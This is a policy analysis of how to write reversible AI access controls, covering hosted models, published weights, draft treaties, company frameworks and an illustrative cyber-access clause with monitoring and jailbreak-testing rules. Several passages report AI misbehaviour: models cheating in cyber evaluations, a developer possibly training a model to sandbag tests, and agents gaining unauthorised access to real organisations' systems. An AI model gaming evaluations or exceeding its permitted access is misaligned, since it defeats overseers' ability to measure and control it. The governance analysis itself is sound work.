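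The remaining harm shrinks with time, because chips wear out and newer ones overtake them. Drafters can also reduce it by controlling where the chips go. One model is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligent AI. Its Article VII would put large groups of AI chips under continuous inspection. If the inspecting agency could no longer be sure that the owners were obeying the limits, the owners would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed off.

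An inspection clause makes exported chips almost as easy to control as a hosted model, but only while the host country admits the inspectors. If the supplier instead rents out computing power from data centres at home, it can end the service without foreign cooperation.

### Published weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines and train it further, for example to remove its safeguards. Restoring a control on the weights after that would mean finding every copy, and no register of copies exists.

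Meta could not undo the leak of its LLaMA model's weights. In February 2023 it offered them only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people continued to share copies.

A government could still restore the rule for future models. It could also forbid websites from hosting models published under the looser rule and companies from selling services based on them. These bans would reduce use by law-abiding firms, but those firms are not the main concern. For models already published, the downgrade is permanent whatever its text says. A reversion clause could even do harm here if cautious governments voted for the downgrade because they believed the clause would protect them.

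Published models become less dangerous with age in some respects. A model that can exploit the software flaws of 2026 will be less useful to an attacker once defenders have patched them. But further training and better tools can make an old model more capable. Ageing also gives the least protection when the condition for a downgrade fails. If the government loosened the control on the condition that defences would hold, and they then fail, every published copy becomes more dangerous just when the government wants the control back.

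### Published methods

A method is even harder to control because there is no file to delete, and it spreads when people teach it or change jobs. Expertise can outlast equipment, as the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants showed.

The 1979 hydrogen bomb case, which *If Anyone Builds It* cites as a precedent, shows how little a court can do to restore secrecy. The US government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the bomb worked. It dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information.

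Publishing methods also weakens limits on training. Draft treaties usually set those limits in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a strong model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they warn that better methods keep making it possible to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

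Suppose governments lift the limit of 10²⁴ for some years, and in that time researchers publish methods that make training four times as efficient. If governments then restored the same limit, a developer could stay within it and still build a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1. A clause that restores only the old number would therefore bring back a weaker control. To regain the earlier protection, governments would have to lower the limit to 2.5 × 10²³.

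To prevent the release of methods, the If Anyone Builds It draft would ban publishing, teaching or funding certain research. Its suggested checks include interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Many governments would reject such severe restrictions, but a control on knowledge has to work before publication.

Publishing a method does not give every reader the ability to use it, because some of the know-how isn't in the paper. The draft cites a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget to build a leading model. AI systems that help with research are probably making that skill less scarce.

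### A test for loosening

A simple model shows how much reversibility is worth. The model and all the numbers in it are illustrative. Loosening a control is worth it if:

b/h > H × t + S + C

- b is the yearly benefit of the looser rule
- h is the yearly chance that the conditions fail
- H is the yearly harm after they fail, until the control returns
- t is the time in years from the failure to the return of control
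- S is the harm that reversion cannot undo
- C is the cost of reverting, such as the disruption to users

If the conditions have a 20 per cent chance of failing each year, they last five years on average. With a benefit of 10 a year, the left side is 10 ÷ 0.2, or 50. The right side is the loss when the conditions fail. The table keeps b at 10, h at 0.2, H at 40 and C at 5.

| Time to restore control (t) | Harm that remains (S) | Total cost of failure | Loosen? |
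|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 | Yes |
| 6 months | 40 | 20 + 40 + 5 = 65 | No |
| About 5 weeks (0.1 years) | 40 | 4 + 40 + 5 = 49 | Yes, barely |
| Immediate | 50 | 0 + 50 + 5 = 55 | No |

Reverting faster can make up for some lasting harm, but once S passes 45 in this example, no speed is enough. Speed is also easy to overestimate, because t includes the time to notice the failure and decide what to do. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 within five hours of the order. In the Iran case, more than six years passed between the first confirmed breaches and the return of sanctions. A delay of six years would bring H × t to 240.

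For a hosted model, if detection, decision and shutdown take one week in total and S is 10, the loss from a failure is about 16, so loosening is worth it even if the conditions last only 19 months on average. For published weights, if the model stays dangerous for five years after the conditions fail, it does harm of 40 a year while honest users keep their benefit of 10. The net loss is 30 a year, or 150 over the five years. Nobody can restore the control, so t and C no longer matter. Publication is worth it only if the conditions last more than 15 years on average, which few people would predict for AI.

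The model treats h as constant, though attackers improve, and ignores false alarms, which impose the cost C when nothing has failed. It also uses averages, so it treats a 90 per cent chance that S is zero and a 10 per cent chance that it is 400 the same as a certain 40, though a government might reasonably refuse to risk the 400. S is usually the hardest of the six numbers to estimate, and for published weights and methods it determines the answer.

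### Company policies and the EU AI Act

The leading AI companies have written policies that tie protections to capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that a model that reaches the "High" capability level not be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, because of the model's hacking ability.

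An internal group at OpenAI recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees its decisions. The people who would gain from a release therefore decide whether the conditions for it hold.

The same version lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in its 2024 and 2025 versions. Neither clause includes a procedure for restoring the protections if the competitor later improves its safeguards. Each company could then cite the other as its reason for staying at the lower level.

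Companies can also change the policies themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing group METR, lists terms that these policies share, including commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the protections are ready, and procedures for updating the policy. Google DeepMind can likewise revise its framework, which also ties protections to capability levels. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, and it also expects to update its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for Californian and EU law. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but a condition that the company can rewrite gives outsiders little assurance.

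OpenAI has proposed something closer to a permission that lapses. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September during its second pause, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Without an adequate document, the run would stay stopped. OpenAI describes full safety cases, the structured arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. If regulators judged the documents, the party that wants the looser rule would bear the burden of proof.

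Article 7(3) of the EU AI Act is the nearest thing in existing law to a downgrade of an AI entry. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, and attaches extra duties to them. As adopted in 2024, the article lets the European Commission remove a use from the list if it no longer poses significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six.

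This is an ordinary downgrade, because the conditions only have to hold on the day a use is removed from the list. If they later stop holding, the use does not return automatically. The Commission would have to add it again under Article 7(1), with another three to six months for objections. That article also sets a different test, which requires the use to be at least as risky as those already listed. A use could therefore pose a significant risk again and still not qualify for relisting. The Commission could avoid this by attaching a review date to each removal, or legislators could let it relist a use whenever the original reasons for removal no longer apply.

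Most of what this article covers is technically easy to undo. An employer, for example, can stop using a hiring program in a day. The lasting harm is to the applicants the program has already rejected unfairly, and national courts can compensate at least some of them.

### Who could relax a limit under the draft treaties

The draft AI treaties deal more with imposing limits than with relaxing them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, whose training limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Many would have governments revise the limit regularly, yearly in one case and every couple of months in another, mainly because a fixed limit weakens as methods improve. One proposal sets a condition for relief by banning the riskiest development until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

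Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, is closer to a conditional downgrade. It would allow development above a computing threshold under strict oversight. An international network of government safety institutes would audit the models and the developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Officials would decide when to pause, and the pause would apply to training, where stopping is most effective. A pause could not recall a model whose weights the developer had already published.

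Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose stopping the advance towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely, potentially for decades. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and the limits could change after the agreement takes effect. Keeping the council small would make changes quicker. But if every change needs both governments' approval, either one could block a return to the old limit after they had jointly raised it. A reverse veto would solve this by letting the higher limit continue only while both agreed to it.

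The If Anyone Builds It draft has the most detailed rules. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and have an international agency oversee runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The agency's staff could propose a new limit, which a simple majority of the 15-member Executive Council would approve. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. But *Article IV* requires a two-thirds majority to exempt a specific activity, such as medical technology, from the ban, so it would be easier to raise the limit for everyone than to make one exception. The drafters probably did not intend this, and could correct it by requiring a two-thirds majority for any increase.

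The agency's head could change a limit immediately where "inaction poses a security risk", but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. Since the power is for emergencies, the head would mainly use it to tighten limits. If the Council then did nothing, the looser limit would return, whereas inaction under Resolution 2231 restores the sanctions. At least no Council member would have a veto, though the five permanent members of the Security Council, which would all have seats on the agency's Council, might not accept that.

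Other parts of the draft would make permissions easier to withdraw. The agency could pause an approved training run if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour, and keep it paused until it judged the run safe. Chip factories that could not be monitored would have to stop production. *Article XIII*, from If Anyone Builds It, lets the agency test permitted models and use the results to decide whether the limits need revising. But the draft treats a request to train as approved if the agency neither answers nor asks for more time within 30 days, so an overworked agency could approve a dangerous run by accident.

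Lifting the ban on superintelligence would take an amendment. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV*, an amendment fails if a single country votes against it, so any one government could keep the ban in place. The same rule would apply to restoring the ban. If the conditions failed after the ban was lifted, one government benefiting from the looser rule could block its return. To avoid this, the parties would need to write the reversion into the amendment that lifted the ban.

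## Tying an AI downgrade to defences and safeguards

Public access to a hosted model is a good candidate for a conditional downgrade, because many people benefit from it and the developer can withdraw it within hours. The clause below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented starting points for negotiation. It covers a hosted model's ability to find and exploit software flaws without human help. The stricter level is "approved users only", the terms on which Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview. The looser level is "general access with safeguards", the terms of Claude Fable 5.

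| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Start | General access begins when the monitor certifies that the conditions hold |
| Defences | 90 per cent of essential operators (power, water, hospitals, banks) fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within three days |
| | 90 per cent of them have passed an outside security assessment in the past year |
| | Defenders stop the strongest model tested, with its safeguards off, in at least 18 of 20 attacks on a test network built to the same standard |
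| Safeguards | Outside testers find no universal jailbreak in 200 hours of expert work, before release and every three months after |
| | The developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours |
| | Attackers carry out no more than two confirmed serious attacks through the service in six months |
| Availability | Once an open-weight model matches the ability, the "approved users only" rule lapses at that level of ability but still applies to anything stronger |
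| Monitor | A public institute with a legal right to test, and a second institute as backup |
| Trigger | A failed test and a failed repeat, or a complaint by any two member governments |
| Reversion | No new users, then approved users only, then full suspension |
| End date | Six months after the start, unless the members renew |

### Measuring the defences

The three-day limit lies between two British standards. Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed security certificate, gives organisations 14 days to install a fix for a critical flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for much faster patching on 1 December 2026 in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It wants internet-facing systems patched "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

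In practice, organisations have been slower than either standard. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws it examined in firewalls and other devices at the edge of company networks during the year, and that the median fix took 32 days. Those figures predate the 2026 surge in AI-discovered flaws, so current figures could be better or worse.

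The limit applies only to critical flaws because fast patching has drawbacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that American policymakers are worried about outages that seem to come partly from mass patching of flaws found by AI. Operators would be tempted to label awkward flaws as less than critical. Using an outside list avoids that. One example is the catalogue of flaws under active attack that CISA, the American cyber defence agency, maintains.

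The number of patches would be a poor measure of defences. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. The count rises when AI finds more flaws, even if hospitals haven't installed the fixes.

Figures on how many essential operators are well defended are harder to find. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports advice that operators of critical infrastructure should use the help available and invest much more, but a downgrade clause needs a count of those that are well defended. Outside assessors can provide that count. In 2025 the UK's National Audit Office reported that independent reviews of 58 critical government IT systems had found significant gaps. Relying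 on operators' own reports would repeat the weakness of the ivory seizure database, to which most governments sent no reports for 2023.

The capacity to respond to attacks could serve as an early warning. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some security companies are turning away clients because they cannot keep up with the rise in attacks, though others in the industry disagree. The monitor could publish the average wait for an emergency response team, but the evidence is too thin to make that wait a trigger.

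### Whether the defence condition would hold now

The defence condition would almost certainly fail today. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software built for security testing that lets AI models run much of an attack. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses was new and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. This is direct evidence that many organisations leave known flaws open. The findings don't measure essential operators specifically, but together with Verizon's figures they make 90 per cent compliance within three days very unlikely.

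A condition based on attacks would be harder to judge than one based on defences. The phrase "a marked rise" gives no figure to test, and the rise was reported late. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Experts had still not seen one on 3 November. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise to September, so public confirmation came at least eight weeks after the rise began.

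The cause is unclear too. The NCSC attributed the attackers' low costs to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A developer can try to cut off resellers, who sell unauthorised access to hosted models, but it has no control over open models. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used each. Under a stop clause like the saiga's, which requires proven harm from the trade, every developer could blame someone else's model. The illustrative clause avoids this argument because the monitor only has to check whether defences are good enough.

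Restoring the control would also take a tool away from defenders. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. But David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI favours attackers for now, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The compromise is a broad list of approved users, including essential operators and maintainers of widely used software.

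### Why fixed thresholds go stale

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that the model must break into. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones, a range with weak defences and a planted route for the attacker. Mythos Preview finished it that month. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended range with no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to stay unsolved "for a lot longer".

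OpenAI released all three models between July and November, so the success rate went from zero to 100 per cent within about five months. Parties to a treaty that used Zero Energy as its threshold would have had almost no warning, and then no way to tell one strong model from another.

Extrapolating the trend would not have solved the problem, because the estimated trend itself changed within months. AISI measures the length, in human working time, of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Drafters who relied on the first estimate would have allowed for 2.8-fold growth in a year, while the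 second implies nearly sixfold growth.

Standards for defence also become outdated. The NCSC now considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Patching within three days may be fast enough against one generation of models but far too slow against the next.

The illustrative clause deals with this by using the strongest model to check the fixed numbers. Every quarter, the monitor would build a test network to the required standard, with fixes installed on the three-day schedule and a security team on watch. The strongest model tested would then attack it 20 times. If the defenders stopped fewer than 18 attacks, and failed a repeat test too, the standard would be considered too weak. General access would stop until the monitor had set a tougher standard and operators had met it.

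Twenty runs are enough to separate good defences from mediocre ones. Defences that stop 95 per cent of attacks would pass about 92 per cent of the time, while those that stop 70 per cent would pass less than 4 per cent of the time. Running the model 20 times would cost about $3,400, based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Building realistic networks and staffing their defence would cost much more.

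Zero Energy could not serve as this test in its present form because it had no security team. Zorz lists as further limits the network's small size, fixes that dated from before September 2026, and a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC warned that the result "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its standards.

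The strongest model tested may not be the strongest in existence. AISI's published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI models, though it expects to test others. Developers that want general access should therefore have to submit their best model for this test, including any they use only internally. One company could then lose general access because a competitor had built a model that was better at attacking. That is harsh on a developer that did nothing wrong, but the condition is meant to protect hospitals and power companies, which face the same danger whoever built the model.

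### Testing the safeguards

AISI switched the safeguards off for Zero Energy, so the result shows what an attacker could gain by defeating them but not how hard that would be. AISI has measured the difficulty separately, and the British government summarised its findings in December 2025 in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase.

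A clause that required unbreakable safeguards would therefore never take effect. A clause can work if it instead requires safeguards to withstand a set number of hours of expert attempts to break them. Requiring 200 hours is demanding but probably achievable, since Fable 5 withstood more than 1,000 hours of attempts in its bug bounty. The comparison is loose, because many part-time bounty hunters may achieve less in 1,000 hours than a skilled team would in 200.

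Attackers only have to find a jailbreak once, and can then share it. A search that takes 200 hours at $100 an hour costs $20,000, or $20 each if 1,000 people use the result. So a developer that learns of a jailbreak should also have to block it, or send all hacking requests to a weaker model, within 48 hours. Testing has to continue after release because attackers keep learning and developers keep adjusting their classifiers. The three-month interval is modelled on the IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran.

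The 72-hour deadline for incident reports comes from the EU's NIS2 directive, which requires essential operators to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

A duty to report incidents works only if companies look for them. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The clause should require such searches on a schedule, because a company that never checked its logs would otherwise appear to have had no incidents.

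The same problem affects the limit on confirmed misuse. CITES governments worried that good policing would count against them in the ivory figures, and a developer that investigates thoroughly will find more attacks than one that doesn't. The limit should therefore exclude attacks that the developer stopped and reported before they did damage. The monitor should also collect evidence from victims and the police, so that the count does not depend on the developer.

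### When an open model catches up

Restoring the control on a hosted model achieves less once anyone can download a model with the same ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI estimated that open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects that during 2027 open models will reach the ability that the latest closed models have shown.

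How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones depends on the measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, finished a cyber range called The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Its developer released it about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish that range. But the best closed models finished it in six or seven of ten attempts. When the testers gave the models known flaws in a web browser and asked for working attacks, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

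One success in ten is also weak evidence, because it is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The monitor should declare a match only when an open model equals the hosted one on several tests, with enough runs to be confident in the result.

Suppose that each year general access gives honest users 10 of benefit, and misuse does 40 of harm once the defences have failed. Reversion is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than a quarter of the misuse, which it wouldn't if most attackers switched to an open model. Price would not stop them from switching. AISI estimated that a full run on its range cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

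At that point the "approved users only" rule lapses for abilities the open model has, while safeguards and incident reporting continue. These duties burden honest users much less than losing access would, and they still hinder attackers who lack the skill or patience to run their own model. Anything stronger than the best open model remains under the full rule, so the threshold on the control list rises as open models improve, without renegotiation.

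Under OpenAI's framework, the company judges whether a competitor's release justifies lower requirements. The illustrative clause gives that kind of decision to the monitor. The clause should also prevent a developer from justifying a downgrade with weights that it or its partners published, since a company could otherwise escape the control by making the ability public.

### From a failed test to a closed service

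The start rule copies the 2002 conditions on ivory sales, which let governments hold up the trade by pointing to missing data.

Iran restricted inspectors for years without losing its sanctions relief, so the monitor needs a legal right to test. If a developer blocks a test for 14 days, the condition counts as failed. The monitor can also be at fault for a gap in testing. During a test in July 2026, AI agents that AISI was running acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the beginning of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In such a case, the backup institute would take over. If it could not, the service would accept no new users until testing resumed, but existing users would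 keep their access.

Two failed tests are required because relying on one would cause too many false alarms. The monitor would repeat a failed test within three weeks. A complaint needs the support of two governments because, in 2020, the United States tried to restore sanctions on Iran without the backing of any other participant. Once either trigger is met, the control returns unless two-thirds of the members vote to continue general access. Resolution 2231 also restores controls by default, but here no member would have a veto.

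| What fails | First step | Next step if the failure continues |
|---|---|---|
| A defence condition | No new users, at once | Approved users only, after 14 days |
| The jailbreak test or incident reporting | No new users, at once | Approved users only, after 24 hours |
| The limit on serious attacks, or access for the monitor | Approved users only, after 24 hours | Full suspension, after 14 days |
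| Control of the model itself, or of approved users' accounts | Full suspension, at once | |

The steps follow the CITES stop clauses, which let a committee halt a trade "in whole or in part". The US government also restored access to Anthropic's models in steps in June 2026. Full suspension is for cases where even approved users' accounts are dangerous, for example because thieves have taken them over.

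The first step must be immediate, because notice would start a rush of sign-ups, like the buying that CITES governments try to prevent before a stricter listing takes effect. It is also the weakest step, because an attacker may already have an account. When outside defences fail, existing customers have done nothing wrong, and 14 days gives operators time to join the approved list. A safeguards failure leaves less time because attackers can exploit it immediately. A 24-hour deadline is practical, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the government's order.

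Before general access begins, the developer should have to show in a drill that it can cut off ordinary users without cutting off approved ones, to avoid a blanket shutdown like Anthropic's in June.

Existing customers would keep the rest of the model and lose only its help with finding and exploiting flaws. The contract exemption in Resolution 2231 and the American wind-down periods for business with Iran would not suit this case, because an existing customer may be the attacker. Only essential operators and maintainers of important software, with contracts registered in advance, would keep that help without a break. Customers of a hosted service have no unsold stock, so they would lose less than a horn dealer would.

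The permission would end after six months, roughly the time open models take to catch up. If members did nothing, access would again be limited to approved users, as a time-limited CITES quota falls to zero. Yugoslavia's sanctions relief was renewed for shorter periods, which gave businesses too little security, while the interval between CITES conferences would be much too long. A final test report would be due at least ten days before the vote, as in Resolution 988, and members could vote in writing so that nobody lost access because of a missed meeting.

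### A second case in biology

The same design could govern a hosted model's ability to guide people through laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The main defence here is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that sell custom DNA check each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium screen orders voluntarily, and the group has long put their share of world capacity at about 80 per cent. That share is reassuring only if buyers cannot go elsewhere. In cyber defence, each operator that patches its systems protects itself, so raising the average helps. But a would-be poisoner or terrorist needs only one careless DNA supplier. If 38 of 40 suppliers screen perfectly, someone willing to try all 40 can still get the order filled by one of the other two.

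Test orders are a better measure than membership. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A clause could require regulators to send test orders to every supplier each quarter. The condition would fail if any supplier could still sell after failing twice. These tests also become outdated. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI protein-design tools could produce sequences that screening software missed, and that updated software caught most of them.

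Screening shows whether the outside world is protected, but to judge whether a model makes people more dangerous, the monitor would need evidence about its users. The best study so far is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices were given a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the whole set, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

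The trial supports the limited claim that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It would have been reasonable evidence for loosening a control on those models, but it does not show that they made no difference. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that success was 1.4 times as likely with AI as without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, the upper end of which would be a serious increase.

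So few people finished the whole set that the trial could not have reliably detected even a doubling. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. A clause that relied on such a trial should specify its size, because otherwise a developer could get the result it wanted by running a small one.

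The tested models were also at least six months old when the study appeared in February 2026, and well over a year old by December. A six-month renewal would nearly always come due before a trial of the current model had finished. The monitor could instead compare the new model with the old one on quick written and laboratory-planning tests. If the new model scored about the same, the old trial would still count. If it scored clearly higher, the old result would expire, and only approved users could use the new model until a new trial was complete.

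Loosening a control can require stronger evidence in biology than in software. Fewer ordinary users need help with dangerous viruses, so a mistaken restriction does less harm, and a pandemic can't be fixed with an update the way a software flaw can. A biological control should therefore stay in place if a trial is inconclusive.

### Pressure on the clause

Companies, operators and even the models could distort the measurements. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated throughout its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look stronger than it is, which leads to unnecessary restrictions. A developer could also train a model to do badly on familiar tests to keep it off the control list. The monitor can reduce both problems by keeping its tests secret, replacing them often and reading the records of how a model reached its result. This is expensive, because the Zero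 Energy range took five months to build and a new range for every quarterly test would require several teams working at once.

Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes the first time AISI was left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Whatever the reason, testers who need a developer's permission have an incentive to avoid offending it, because they could lose access at the next release. A legal right of access removes most of that incentive. Funding the tests through a levy on all developers, and having the monitor choose the testers, would remove much of what remains.

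Commercial pressure will be strongest when the control is due to return, because the company would be losing customers and its government might not want to hurt a national champion. The voting rule helps, because a two-thirds majority would have to defend continued access in public after published tests had failed. Limiting the reversion to one ability helps more. Fable 5's classifiers diverted only a few per cent of sessions, even with biology and chemistry included, and a company can probably survive losing so little of its business.

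The clause does not bind a developer whose government stays outside the agreement. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests, and anyone can now run it without the developer's knowledge. Members would still gain something from restricting their own stronger models, because today's frontier abilities would take perhaps four to seven months longer to reach everyone. Operators would have to repair their defences in that time, because restricting hosted models at that level would not give them much protection afterwards.
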